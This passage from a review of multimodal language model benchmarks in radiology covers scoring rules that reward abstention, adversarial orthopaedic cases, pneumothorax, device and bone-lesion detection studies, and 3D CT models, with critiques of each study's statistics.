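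The second version, released in mid-2026, allowed readers to answer "I don't know" and asked them to rate each diagnosis from 0 (a guess) to 4 (certain). ReachMD's interview with Datta explains the scoring. A right answer earns its confidence rating in points and a wrong answer loses the same number, while "I don't know" scores zero. Three imaginary readers of ten scans show the effect:

| Reader | Right answers | Wrong answers | "I don't know" | Points |
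|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, all rated 4 | 0 | 4 | 24 |
| B | 7, all rated 4 | 3, all rated 4 | 0 | 28 − 12 = 16 |
| C | 7, all rated 4 | 3, all rated 1 | 0 | 28 − 3 = 25 |

Reader B is more accurate than Reader A, 70% against 60%, but scores eight points lower because of three confident mistakes. Reader C makes the same mistakes as B, but with little confidence, and scores higher than both.

The rule has a weakness. If a reader has a probability p of being right and states confidence c, the expected score is

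c × p − c × (1 − p) = c(2p − 1).

The expected score is positive whenever p is above one half, and it grows with c. Someone who is 60% sure expects 0.8 points from a rating of 4 but only 0.4 from a rating of 2. The best strategy is to claim certainty about anything more likely right than wrong and abstain on the rest, so the rule rewards good abstention but penalises honest ratings in the middle of the scale. The Brier score avoids this problem because its expected value is best when the stated probability is the true one.

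The results cover 200 cases and 16 models. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a panel of radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 points, and the highest-scoring model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. (At four points per case, the maximum would be 800, so the team presumably multiplied the points by 2.5.) Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy among the models, close to that of the radiologists.

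The same score can represent different numbers of correct diagnoses. A reader who answered all 200 cases with full confidence and got 138 right and 62 wrong would score 760, as would a reader who got 76 right with full confidence and answered "I don't know" to the other 124. The second reader's advice would be more reliable, but someone else would have to diagnose most of the cases.

The radiologists' score is modest. They would have scored 1,320 if they had been right on 83% of cases, as on the first version, and fully confident each time. They must have been less accurate, less confident or more willing to abstain, and the two versions are not comparable. Abstention may also explain part of Gemini 3 Pro's strong raw accuracy, because a guess is sometimes right but "I don't know" never counts as a correct diagnosis.

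A third measure in the second version, the handover index, combines the reliability of a model's answers, the share of cases it handles alone, and its success in passing uncertain cases to a specialist. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored highest on this index. A different model came first on each of the three measures, so a buyer who chose by accuracy alone would not get the model that is best at identifying cases it can't read reliably.

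The Decoder also reports the team's view that several models would have scored much better if they had abstained more often. This was clearest among open-weight models and those trained for medicine, which answered nearly every case, were frequently wrong, and often rated their confidence as medium or high. Abstaining would have helped because, under the expected-score formula, any group of equally confident answers lowers the total if more than half are wrong.

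A model's stated confidence matters because readers act on it. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes an August 2026 study in which a model's confidence was linked to better use of its advice on chest scans. If a model states the same confidence in its right and wrong answers, that confidence can't help the radiologist decide which ones to trust.

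The team plans to add new models to the second version as companies release them, and has announced a full paper analyzing costs and errors. Until that paper appears, the ranking is best treated as provisional and specific to mid-2026.

### Cases chosen to mislead models

RadLE's cases are difficult for people as well. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, October 2026) went further and included only cases with a feature that experienced doctors expected to mislead a model relying on familiar patterns. Some cases had a second fracture that is easy to overlook, an implant whose type decides the treatment, or a patient history that contradicts the scan. In others, the right decision was not to intervene.

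The 32 cases came from real patients, most with bone or joint problems, and the documented course of treatment was the reference standard. Seven systems answered through their public websites. An answer passed only if acting on it would have been acceptable care for the patient. On the 11 multiple-choice cases, the system also had to reach the right option by sound reasoning.

| System | Cases passed, out of 32 | Pass rate |
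|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | 8 | 25.0% |
| Sarvam 105B | 8 | 25.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 7 | 21.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 7 | 21.9% |
| Perplexity Sonar 2 | 7 | 21.9% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 5 | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek Vision | 5 | 15.6% |

The systems' ranking means little, because the difference between the best and worst could easily be due to chance. Six patients appear twice, once in each question format, so there are only 26 different patients and the published intervals understate the uncertainty. Perplexity's figure counts some answers it never gave, because technical failures stopped four of its runs.

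The individual cases are more informative than the totals. One X-ray taken after a road accident showed fractures in the thigh bone and the kneecap, and only two of the seven systems found both. On another patient's hip X-ray, all seven missed the same hidden second fracture. Radiologists make this mistake too, and call the temptation to stop looking after finding one abnormality "satisfaction of search".

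One case paired a scan with a clinical history written to contradict it. All seven systems picked the correct option, but three failed the case because they had misread the image. The pass rate was 57%, and would have been 100% if only the chosen option had counted.

Sharma and colleagues found that none of the failing answers expressed doubt, asked for a better image or declined to answer. Unlike the second version of RadLE, the test did not offer "I don't know" as an option, but the systems could still hedge in their free-text answers. Some answers that passed did hedge, by covering every reasonable treatment. On one case of neck disease, all seven systems passed in free text, but only one passed when it had to pick an option.

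On nine of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong option, so Sharma and colleagues warned that asking a second company's model is not really a second opinion. Pairs of systems gave the same verdict on a case 74% of the time, compared with 67% if their failures had been independent. Some of that excess would arise with any readers, human or not, because some cases are harder than others, so the shared wrong options are stronger evidence of a common weakness.

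ClinEdge provides little evidence on how models compare with radiologists, because no doctors took the test. Sharma and colleagues write that a surgical trainee should be able to handle the material, but they have no scores to support this. Many cases depend on the choice of operation, which is a surgeon's decision. The lead grader was an orthopaedic surgeon, and none of the 19 doctors on the review panel is listed as a radiologist. The team plans to add a physician baseline and repeated runs to the next version.

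### What hard cases say about ordinary ones

Testing on patients unlike those a system will meet in use creates spectrum bias. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that they introduced it on purpose, to find the limits of the models. A simple calculation shows how much it can matter. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 scans in a hospital are as hard as RadLE's, and that a model gets 30% of these right while radiologists get 83%. Suppose also that on the other 980 the model gets 95% right and the radiologists 98%. Then:

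- model: 0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 95% = 93.7%
- radiologists: 0.02 × 83% + 0.98 × 98% = 97.7%

In this example, the 53-point gap on hard cases shrinks to four points overall, and the hard cases account for only about one of those four. The figures for ordinary scans are invented, but they show that a hospital can't use RadLE to predict how a model would do on a normal day's work. Sharma and colleagues likewise warn against reading ClinEdge's failure rates as everyday error rates. But averages hide the difference on difficult cases, where the model would misread 14 of 20 and the radiologists three or four, and these are the patients who most need an expert.

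The way researchers choose hard cases can also favour one side. MedXpertQA's filters lowered its human baseline, while ClinEdge's selection directly disadvantages the models. RadLE excludes cases with a broad differential diagnosis, which probably helps the radiologists because the remaining cases are ones an expert can plausibly diagnose from one image. A large gap in either direction is therefore partly a result of how the cases were selected.

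A case that doctors find hard is not necessarily hard for a model, as García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón found with the questions in Spain's specialty examinations. A set of scans that doctors consider difficult may therefore miss some of a model's weak points.

A model that scores well on difficult tests may still be unreliable on easy ones. The five best models that Kelly and colleagues tested answered 96% to 98% of the easy prompts correctly on a single attempt. When the models had to be right across repeated attempts and closely related versions of a question, their average fell to 85.8%. A hospital would need that kind of consistency on thousands of routine scans. It would also need to know how often a model reports disease in healthy people, which RadLE can't measure because all its cases have a diagnosis to find.

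## How well do models find abnormalities on ordinary X-rays?

In a detection study, researchers ask a model one question, such as whether an X-ray shows a collapsed lung, about hundreds or thousands of patients. Most of these studies include normal X-rays as well as abnormal ones, so they can show how often a model reports disease in healthy people.

### Collapsed lungs

The largest test of this kind is *Large-scale evaluation of multimodal large language models for pneumothorax detection* (2026). In October and November 2025, radiologists in İzmir, Turkey, sent 10,675 chest X-rays from a public collection to GPT-4o, Gemini 2 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. The models had to answer 1 if a pneumothorax (collapsed lung) was present or strongly suspected, and 0 if not. The team checked the answers against outlines that other radiologists had drawn around each pneumothorax. By this standard, 22.3% of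 the X-rays showed a pneumothorax. The study counted a pneumothorax as small if it covered less than about 1% of the image and large if it covered more than about 3%.

| Size of collapse | Films | Sensitivity, lowest to highest of the three models |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,302 | 17% to 20% |
| Medium | 839 | 16% to 25% |
| Large | 238 | 19% to 36% |

Even the best model missed 64% of the large collapses. All three models had a specificity above 90%. Gemini had the highest accuracy, 79%, but answering "no" to every film would have scored 78%. The accuracy figures by size are even more misleading. For large collapses they are 98% to 99%, apparently because the calculation covered all 10,675 films and ignored false alarms. Calculated this way, a model that never reported a collapse would score 97.8%.

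Ruling out a condition takes high sensitivity, so that few patients who have it are missed, and high specificity doesn't make up for low sensitivity. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 breathless patients have a collapsed lung, and that a model has a sensitivity of 25% and a specificity of 95%. It correctly flags 25 of the 100 and wrongly flags 45 of the other 900. Of the 930 patients it clears, 75 have a collapsed lung, so a negative result lowers a patient's risk only from 10% to 8%.

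The İzmir team suggests that the models could help confirm a collapse instead. That seems optimistic, because only 25 of the 70 flagged patients in the example (36%) have one. A flag might justify moving a film up the radiologist's queue, but not treating the patient.

Prompt wording may explain part of the low sensitivity. *Evaluating AI Models for Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* (Chetla, Patel and colleagues, 2025) used 2,000 films from the same collection, half of them showing a collapsed lung. Its prompt framed the task as a board examination question and listed the signs to check. GPT-4o found 57% of the collapses and correctly ruled one out in 71% of the other films. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 88% of the collapses but correctly ruled one out in only 27.5% of the other films, for a balanced accuracy of 58%. Gemini 2 Pro's results in the İzmir study imply about 59%. Gemini 2.5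 Pro answered "yes" far more often than Gemini 2 Pro, but it was no better at telling films with a collapse from those without.

### Size of the collapse and age of the patient

Bulut, Akkan Öz and colleagues (2025), in *New frontiers in radiologic interpretation*, tested 172 emergency patients in Ankara with collapsed lungs confirmed by CT. They gave each X-ray to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 on three different days in late December, presumably of 2024, and told the models that the patient was breathless or had chest pain. In the study's best-known result, GPT-4o found 81.6% of large collapses and 42.2% of small ones in patients over 12. Those figures count a collapse as found only if all three answers were right, and looser rules give different figures.

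| Model and patients | All three answers right | At least two right | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, over 12, large collapse (103) | 81.6% | 90.3% | 98.1% |
| GPT-4o, over 12, small collapse (45) | 42.2% | 82.2% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4o, 12 and under (24) | 20.8% | 41.7% | 83.3% |
| Claude 3.5, over 12 (148) | 64.9% | 78.4% | 89.2% |
| Claude 3.5, 12 and under (24) | 12.5% | 75.0% | 83.3% |
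| Gemini 2.0, over 12 (148) | 57.4% | 64.9% | 66.2% |
| Gemini 2.0, 12 and under (24) | 20.8% | 50.0% | 75.0% |

On small collapses, GPT-4o's results were almost exactly what a random process would produce if it answered "pneumothorax" 74% of the time. Such a process would get all three answers right in 41% of cases, at least two in 83% and at least one in 98%. The agreement between GPT-4o's three answers was also close to chance, with a kappa of 0.04. Every patient in the study had a collapsed lung, so the study doesn't show how often GPT-4o would have reported one in a healthy patient.

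All three models did far worse in children under the strictest scoring rule. But there were only 24 children, and the gap depends heavily on the rule. When two right answers out of three were enough, Claude found 75.0% of the collapsed lungs in children and 78.4% in the older group. Bulut and colleagues suggest that children's small lungs, flexible ribs and lower-dose films make the edge of the lung harder to see, and that such films are rare in training data, but they did not test these explanations.

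*Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-5 for Detecting Pediatric Pneumothorax on Chest Radiographs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a later study with better evidence on children. The researchers tested ChatGPT-5 in October 2025 on 380 X-rays of patients under 18 in Taipei, half with a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) and half normal. Two certified radiologists set the reference standard, and a third settled disagreements. ChatGPT-5 detected 57% to 61% of the collapsed lungs, depending on the prompt, and correctly identified 96% to 98% of the normal X-rays as normal. When it detected a collapsed lung, it named the correct side more than 96% of the time.

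ChatGPT-5 found large lung collapses much more often than small ones, but the detection rates depended on how size was defined. Under an American guideline, a collapse is small if the top of the lung has dropped by less than 3 cm. By that definition, ChatGPT-5 found 18% to 22% of small collapses and 75% to 79% of large ones. Under a British guideline, which uses a 2 cm cutoff for the gap beside the middle of the lung, it found 41% to 46% of small collapses and 85% to 88% of large ones. Two studies that report sensitivity for "small" collapses may therefore cover quite different X-rays.

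The researchers left out blurred films and patients with pneumonia or a chest tube, so ChatGPT-5 would probably do worse in a busy emergency department. Single-task systems also do worse on small lesions. Wang and colleagues cite a large test by Plesner and colleagues in which the sensitivity of commercial chest X-ray software often fell as the abnormality got smaller.

### Tubes and catheters

Patients in intensive care often have a breathing tube, a feeding tube and a central line (a catheter in a large vein near the heart). Doctors use an X-ray to check that each is in the right place, because a feeding tube in a lung can kill. *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment* (Güzel, Özenbaş and Saravi, 2026) scored models separately on whether they could detect a device and whether they could tell if its position was safe.

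In March 2026, researchers gave GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6 4,813 X-rays that radiologists had already labelled. Two of the researchers, both radiologists, also read 377 of the X-rays without knowing the labels or the models' answers. The team chose these 377 to include more misplaced devices than usual. The table gives balanced accuracy on these 377 X-rays.

| Question | Radiologists | Best model |
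|---|---|---|
| Is there a breathing tube? | 97.0% and 97.0% | 83.9% (Gemini) |
| Is there a feeding tube? | 95.5% and 95.2% | 69.0% (Claude) |
| Is there a central line? | 74.3% and 89.2% | 50.4% (Gemini) |
| Is the breathing tube misplaced? | 64.1% and 74.8% | 50.0% (Claude) |
| Is the feeding tube misplaced? | 57.4% and 59.0% | 50.3% (GPT-4o) |
| Is the central line misplaced? | 62.0% and 70.6% | 55.1% (Gemini) |

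The models could often detect a breathing tube, but they did little better than chance at judging its position. On the full set, Claude judged position with 99.2% accuracy but missed all ten misplaced tubes, because it called every tube normal even though its prompt told it to answer "abnormal" when in doubt.

The radiologists' scores on position are also modest. They read the films on laptops without zooming in, and they agreed only weakly with each other about feeding tubes, so the reference standard for position is probably unreliable. This makes any exact figure for the gap between radiologists and models less reliable, but both radiologists did better than every model on all six questions.

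On the full set, the models also reported a central line on 72% to 92% of the films that had none. They may have mistaken other tubes for central lines, since only three films had no device at all and nearly all the films without a central line therefore showed some other tube. This seems more likely than Güzel and colleagues' explanation, that 97.8% of the films did have a central line, because specificity uses only the films without one and the models could not know how common lines were in the collection. On 200 Spanish films, the rate of false reports fell to between 30% and 37%.

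Newer models still judge position poorly. *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (Erickson and Salehi, November 2026) tested Qwen3.8, Gemma 4 and the radiology-capable MedGemma 1.5 on 500 films from the same collection. It also tested two "decision models", which return a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. The four best systems had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.56, close to chance, at judging the position of central lines.

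The same four systems scored much higher on misplaced breathing tubes, with AUCs of 0.73 to 0.97. However, films with no tube count as negatives for that label, so a system can score well by detecting tubes without judging their position. Almost every film in this collection has a central line, so that shortcut doesn't work for central lines, and the lower central-line result is the better guide to how well the systems judge position.

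### Bone lesions

*Performance of multimodal large language models for the detection and characterization* (2026) tested five models on 3,646 bone X-rays between December 2025 and March 2026, giving them each patient's age and sex. About half of the X-rays showed a tumour or similar lesion. The reference standard was a tissue diagnosis or, particularly for benign lesions, a consensus of expert radiologists.

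| Model | Lesions found | Normal films cleared | Cancers called malignant, out of 228 films |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 68.9% | 91.6% | 28.9% |
| MedGemma 4B | 82.3% | 53.3% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 62.0% | 53.3% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.2% | 20.1% | 71.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 3.8% | 85.1% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 found nearly every lesion because it reported one on almost every film, including 96% of the normal ones. In Güzel and colleagues' study, the same model called almost every tube normal. Its default answer therefore changes with the question, and a hospital would have to check it for each type of finding. GPT-5.2 had the best balance, but it called only about 66 of the 228 cancers malignant.

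Detection also varies with the type of tumour. *Diagnostic Performance and Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models* (Arun, Park and colleagues, 2026) used 257 films from the teaching website Radiopaedia, with the diagnoses recorded there as the reference standard. ChatGPT 5.3 detected a tumour on at least 90% of the films of osteosarcoma, a bone cancer with a distinctive appearance. For Ewing sarcoma, a cancer mainly of children and young adults, it detected a tumour on 31% of films and never named the right disease. Its average stated confidence was 91.5% when it reported no tumour and 83.5% when it reported one, so its confidence would not have alerted a doctor to the misses. Because the films and diagnoses are public, some may have been in its training data.

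### Lung nodules and single-task systems

Most of these studies compare the models with published results for single-task systems tested on other films, such as the AUCs of 0.91 to 0.98 that Thian and colleagues' pneumothorax detector reached on films from several institutions. Those films may have been easier, so the comparison is only rough.

Khovanova, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *A comparative accuracy study of multimodal LLMs, VLM and agent-based framework*, tested different kinds of system on the same 100 X-rays from Moscow, half with lung nodules of 6 to 30 mm. CT within 14 days confirmed the nodules, and CT also confirmed that the normal films were normal. This is a stronger reference standard than in most of the other studies, because a radiologist can easily miss a nodule on an X-ray. Some of the models could not process 17 of the films, which left only 83.

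| System | Kind | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | Image classifier | 73.7% | 68.9% | 71.1% |
| MedRAX | Language model that calls on image classifiers | 55.3% | 84.4% | 71.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General-purpose | 31.6% | 93.3% | 65.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | General-purpose | 31.6% | 84.4% | 60.2% |
| CXR-LLaVA | Radiology-specific | 7.9% | 95.6% | 55.4% |

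Answering "no" every time would have scored 54%. The two systems that relied on image classifiers scored highest, but none of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. Khovanova and colleagues also used the test films to pick the best threshold for BiomedCLIP and MedRAX, which inflates both systems' scores. BiomedCLIP is not a single-task system, since its developers trained it on many kinds of medical image. For purpose-built nodule detectors, the paper cites sensitivities of 76.6% to 87.5% and specificities of 88.7% to 96% on other films.

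In the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues, the image-only model RAD-DINO detected 93.8% of the findings on a set of 80 films, more than any of the three radiologists. But every film in the set showed a finding, which favours any system inclined to answer "yes".

The broadest comparison is in *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026), in which Yang, Vrettos and colleagues tested four decision models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions, in October 2026. For 35 imaging tasks, including X-rays, CT and MRI, they found published results on the same dataset with the same labels and scoring. The best of the four models matched or beat the best published result on 8 tasks, and the median gap was 0.17 in favour of the published results. Choosing the best of the four for each task favoured the decision models, but they had not been trained for these tasks, while many of the published systems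 had been built for a single task. The researchers also compared three of the decision models with text-writing models from the same families on 32 text and image tasks. The text-writing models' balanced accuracy was 3 to 5 points higher, with a smaller difference on images, so answering in text would probably not have closed the gap.

### How far the scores have moved

Haupt, Bischoff and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and April 2026. They used 1,500 films for each of three findings, half of them with the finding. The reference standard came from software that extracted labels from old reports. Each model gave a yes-or-no answer and a confidence score, so Haupt and colleagues could calculate an AUC as well as sensitivity.

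| Finding | GPT-5.4: AUC | GPT-5.4: sensitivity | Gemini 2.5 Pro: AUC | Gemini 2.5 Pro: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.859 | 29.3% | 0.760 | 91.6% |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.836 | 4.3% | 0.745 | 97.3% |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.883 | 42.4% | 0.770 | 67.3% |

GPT-5.4 missed about 96% of the cases of fluid in the lungs, yet its AUC was higher than Gemini's. Its confidence scores ranked the films fairly well, but it almost never answered "yes". Gemini answered "yes" too often, wrongly flagging 76% of the films without fluid in the lungs. A hospital could correct much of this by using a few hundred local films with known answers to set its own threshold on the confidence scores, but a doctor who types a question into a chat window gets only the answer, without a score to adjust. The earlier pneumothorax studies also recorded only a 1 or a 0, so they may have missed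 some ability to rank films.

For context, Haupt and colleagues give the AUCs of CheXNeXt, an older classifier for a fixed list of chest conditions. In the CheXNeXt study, the classifier reached 0.831, 0.924 and 0.901 on the three findings, and practising radiologists 0.888, 0.910 and 0.900. GPT-5.4 is close to these figures for two of the findings and clearly lower for fluid in the lungs, although the two studies used different X-rays and reference standards.

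Radiology-specific models vary just as much. In *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, AIRead found 77.8% of lung opacities (hazy or white areas) on emergency X-rays, with a specificity of 70.6%, while Lingshu found 16.3%. MedGemma found the most cases of fluid around the lungs, at 71.8%, with a specificity of 75.0%.

GPT-4o detected collapsed lungs with a balanced accuracy of 64% on Chetla and colleagues' films, and ChatGPT-5 reached 77% to 79% on the Taipei children's films. Some of the difference is probably because the Taipei films were cleaner. When Wang and colleagues repeated their test with ChatGPT-5.2 in late December 2025, the result did not change significantly. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, so how well those models detect small collapses or misplaced lines is unknown.

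## What has been shown for CT and ultrasound?

A chest X-ray is one image, or at most a few, while a CT scan is a stack of several hundred and an ultrasound examination is a moving image from which the operator saves a handful of frames. In most tests of large multimodal models on CT and ultrasound, a person has already found the relevant part of the examination before the model receives any images.

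### What a CT scan contains

A CT scanner passes X-rays through the body from many angles, and a computer calculates how strongly each small block of tissue, or voxel, absorbs them. A slice is one layer of voxels, typically 512 by 512. Blankemeier, Kumar and colleagues (2024) write in *Merlin* that an abdominal scan can have more than 300 slices and often takes 20 minutes to read. A stack of 300 slices holds about 79 million voxels (300 × 512 × 512), and ten slices chosen from it hold 2.6 million, or about 3%.

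Each voxel in a CT scan has a density value in Hounsfield units, a scale on which air is −1,000 and water is 0. Fat is around −100, most organs lie between about 20 and 70, and dense bone can exceed 1,000. An ordinary digital image has only 256 shades of grey. If software spreads those shades over the range from −1,000 to 1,000, each one covers about 8 units, and a tumour 10 units less dense than the surrounding liver is barely one shade darker. A display window assigns all the shades to a narrower range. With a window 400 units wide, each shade covers about 1.6 units and the same tumour is about six shades darker. Everything outside the window turns solid black or white, so radiologists keep switching windows.

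Models can lose some of the contrast in a CT scan. In *Pillar-0*, Agrawal, Liu and colleagues (2025) criticise leading models from Google, Microsoft and Alibaba for treating CT scans as separate flat slices and reducing the density values to 256 levels. Their own model, Pillar-0, receives each scan through several density windows at once. They report that training it this way raised its AUC on abdomen and pelvis scans by 4.6 points.

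### Who finds the right slice?

In a CT scan with 300 slices one millimetre apart, a lung nodule six millimetres across appears in about six slices. If software sends a model every thirtieth slice, ten in all, the chance that one of them crosses the nodule is 6/30, or 20%. If a radiologist who has seen the nodule picks the ten slices, they will include it. The model then has to interpret the nodule, but doesn't have to find it or check the other 290 slices for anything else. The selection also hints that something is wrong. Radiology's Last Exam gives the reader even more help of this kind, because it reduces each CT case to a single image.

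RadM-Bench, a benchmark published in August 2026, tests how much this help affects diagnostic performance. In *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 360 routine cases from a Chinese teaching hospital, nearly all of them CT, MRI or a mixture of scan types. A radiologist chose the key images for each case, usually one to three. The team also exported the complete CT and MRI series as video clips, with a median of 163 frames per case. Ten models received the patient's history alone, the history with the key images, or the history with the clips.

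Each model listed five diagnoses in order of likelihood. Two certified radiologists, who did not know which model had written each list, gave each diagnosis up to 3 points: 1 for the right class of disease, 2 if it also had the location or the cause, and 3 if it had both. They multiplied the points by a weight that fell from 1.0 for the top-ranked diagnosis to 0.2 for the fifth, and kept the highest result. A fully correct diagnosis in second place scored 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, and the right disease class alone in first place scored 1.

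| Model, mean score out of 3 | History only | With key images | With one frame in five | With every frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| o3 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

All ten models did better with key images than with the history alone. The eight that could process every frame all scored lower with the complete scan than with the key images, by 5% to 31%. Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking scored 0.54 with the complete scan, the same as with no scan.

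Wu and colleagues conclude that the models cannot find the important slices. This is the most likely explanation, but the two conditions also differed in image quality. The clips had lossy video compression, and a radiologist had chosen one window for each series in advance, so the models could not switch windows as a radiologist would. Giving the models the full clip with the key frames marked would separate the effect of having to find the slices from the effect of image quality.

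The average scores also hide a lot of instability. When GPT-4o received every frame instead of the key images, its average score changed only slightly, but its answers differed for about two-thirds of the patients. Its score rose on 110 of the 360 cases and fell on 129.

The second half of the benchmark is 360 English teaching cases from Eurorad, a public website. With key images, o3 scored 1.14 on these cases and 0.79 on the hospital cases. InternVL3-78B, a Chinese open-weight model, did worse on the Eurorad cases, scoring 0.48 against 0.75. Eurorad's cases have been online for years, so some may have been in the training data. Another sign of this is that nine of the ten models scored higher on rare diseases than on common ones when given only the Eurorad histories, while seven of the ten did better on common diseases when given the hospital histories. However, Wu and colleagues did not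 test directly whether the models had trained on these cases, and the two sets also differ in other ways. The teaching cases had a median of six images, compared with two for the hospital cases, and 46% involved rare diseases, compared with 9%.

Language does not seem to explain why o3 did worse on the hospital cases. When the team used software to translate the Chinese histories into English and reran the test, all ten models scored lower, including those trained mainly on English. The translation probably lost clinical detail.

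These results do not compare models with radiologists, who graded the answers but did not read the cases themselves. Even a good radiologist would not score 3 out of 3 from two images and a short history, so the mean of 0.8 may be less poor than it sounds.

### Naming a disease on one slice

RadM-Bench gives the models a history, which can reveal part of the answer. *RadImageNet-VQA* gives them no history. Its test set has 9,000 questions about 1,000 single CT and MRI images, and each image has one expert label. The questions cover the body part, whether anything is abnormal, and which disease is present. In the multiple-choice questions about disease, the wrong options are other diseases of the same body part, and one option is always "no pathology seen".

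Without the images, models scored about 25% on the multiple-choice questions, the same as guessing among four options, and 2% to 10% on the open-ended ones. On two older benchmarks, VQA-RAD and SLAKE, models scored 11.5% to 33% without images. A high score on the newer benchmark would therefore be good evidence that a model can read a slice. With images, models scored high only on recognising the body part.

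| Model | Body part, multiple choice | Disease, multiple choice | Disease, free text | Disease, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 41.2% | 15.8% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.8% | 44.4% | 21.1% | 40% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 89.9% | 47.1% | 11.7% | 60% |
| MedGemma 4B | 84.8% | 36.8% | 30.6% | 66% |

The last column gives balanced accuracy because some models heavily favor one answer. Qwen2.5-VL-3B was right on 78.1% of the questions whose answer was "yes" and 21.4% of those whose answer was "no", a balanced accuracy of about 50%.

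GPT-5 scored 27.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 17.8% when asked whether an image showed any abnormality. Calling every image normal would have scored about 28%, and GPT-5 appears to have done something close to that. *RadImageNet-VQA* suggests that safety training may make these models reluctant to report disease, but did not test this. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with other results, such as GPT-5 readily reporting cysts that did not exist in *Radiology's Last Exam*.

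Training on similar images raised the scores of three open models by 19.5 to 22.5 points on average, and their accuracy at detecting abnormalities rose to between 86% and 88%. They remained weakest at naming the disease. The extra training images came from the same collection as the test images, so the gains may be smaller at another hospital. The benchmark also has no human readers, and each image is a single slice that someone had already selected and labelled.

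### How models take in a whole scan

Since 2024, several groups have built models that process a CT scan as a single 3D volume instead of a series of separate images. Many of these models divide the scan into small cubes, much as other models divide an image into square patches.

Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *NV-Reason-CT*, describe one such model from the chip company Nvidia. Software resizes the scan so that each voxel is 2 mm wide, then keeps a cube 384 mm on each side, centred on the chest or the abdomen. The encoder divides this cube into 13,824 smaller ones, each 16 mm wide, and turns each into a token. The language model receives every token along with its position in depth, height and width, which should help it tell the left kidney from the right.

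Models that take in the whole scan do so in reduced detail. The cube holds about 7 million voxels, less than a tenth of the 79 million in a 300-slice scan, and a 6 mm nodule is only three voxels wide. Other designs compress the scan further. CT-CHAT passes 256 image tokens to its language model, and MedGemma 1.5 takes at most 85 slices.

| Model | Main training data | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
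| Merlin (2024) | 15,331 abdominal CTs with reports and diagnosis codes | A score for how well a scan matches a sentence; draft reports with an added language model |
| CT-CHAT | 47,149 chest CT volumes from 20,000 patients | Answers and reports in text |
| Pillar-0 (November 2025) | About 144,000 CTs of the head, chest and abdomen, and 11,543 breast MRIs | Numbers that a separate classifier turns into findings; no text |
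| NV-Reason-CT (September 2026) | About 70,000 chest and abdominal CT inputs | Answers, reports and explanations in text |

Pillar-0 is an image encoder rather than a large multimodal model. To check a scan for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), Merlin converts the scan and the sentences "pleural effusion is present" and "no pleural effusion" into lists of numbers, then picks the sentence whose numbers are closer to the scan's. Users can look for a new finding by writing a new pair of sentences, without training the model further.

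### How well they detect findings

Merlin's average F1 across 30 abdominal findings was 0.741 on 5,137 scans from its own hospital, Stanford, and 0.647 on scans from outside Stanford. It did well on large, obvious findings such as fluid in the abdomen and an enlarged spleen, and worse on subtle ones such as appendicitis and free air. Blankemeier and colleagues later tested Merlin on 44,098 scans from three other sites, where it did better than the other models they tried.

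The F1 scores need careful reading because the Stanford test used equal numbers of scans with and without each finding. A model that marks every finding as present would have a precision of 50% and a recall of 100% on that test, giving an F1 of 0.667. If the outside test was balanced in the same way, Merlin's F1 of 0.647 was slightly lower than that. Merlin could still be useful, because a model that detects 55% of the cases and correctly marks the finding as absent in 85% of the other scans also has an F1 of 0.647, with far fewer false alarms than a model that marks every finding as present.

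Hamamci, Er and colleagues, who built CT-RATE, the most widely used public collection of chest CTs, trained CT-CHAT on more than 2.7 million question–answer pairs derived from that collection (*Generalist foundation models from a multimodal dataset for 3D computed tomography*, 2026). Its encoder, CT-CLIP, shows how much a score can depend on the formula. CT-CLIP's developers reported an average F1 of 0.71 for 18 findings, but Myronenko and colleagues got 0.40 with the same released model. The developers had set a separate threshold for each finding and had averaged the F1 for patients with the finding and the F1 for patients without it, weighted by the size of each group. Under that kind of average, a model that answers "no" for all 100 patients when 10 have the finding scores 0.85, although its ordinary F1 is 0.

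Myronenko and colleagues compared many systems on about 3,000 CT-RATE volumes, using ordinary F1 averaged over the 18 findings.

| System | How it gives an answer | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| NV-Reason-CT | Text | 0.61 |
| VoxelFM | Classifier trained on the 18 findings | 0.58 |
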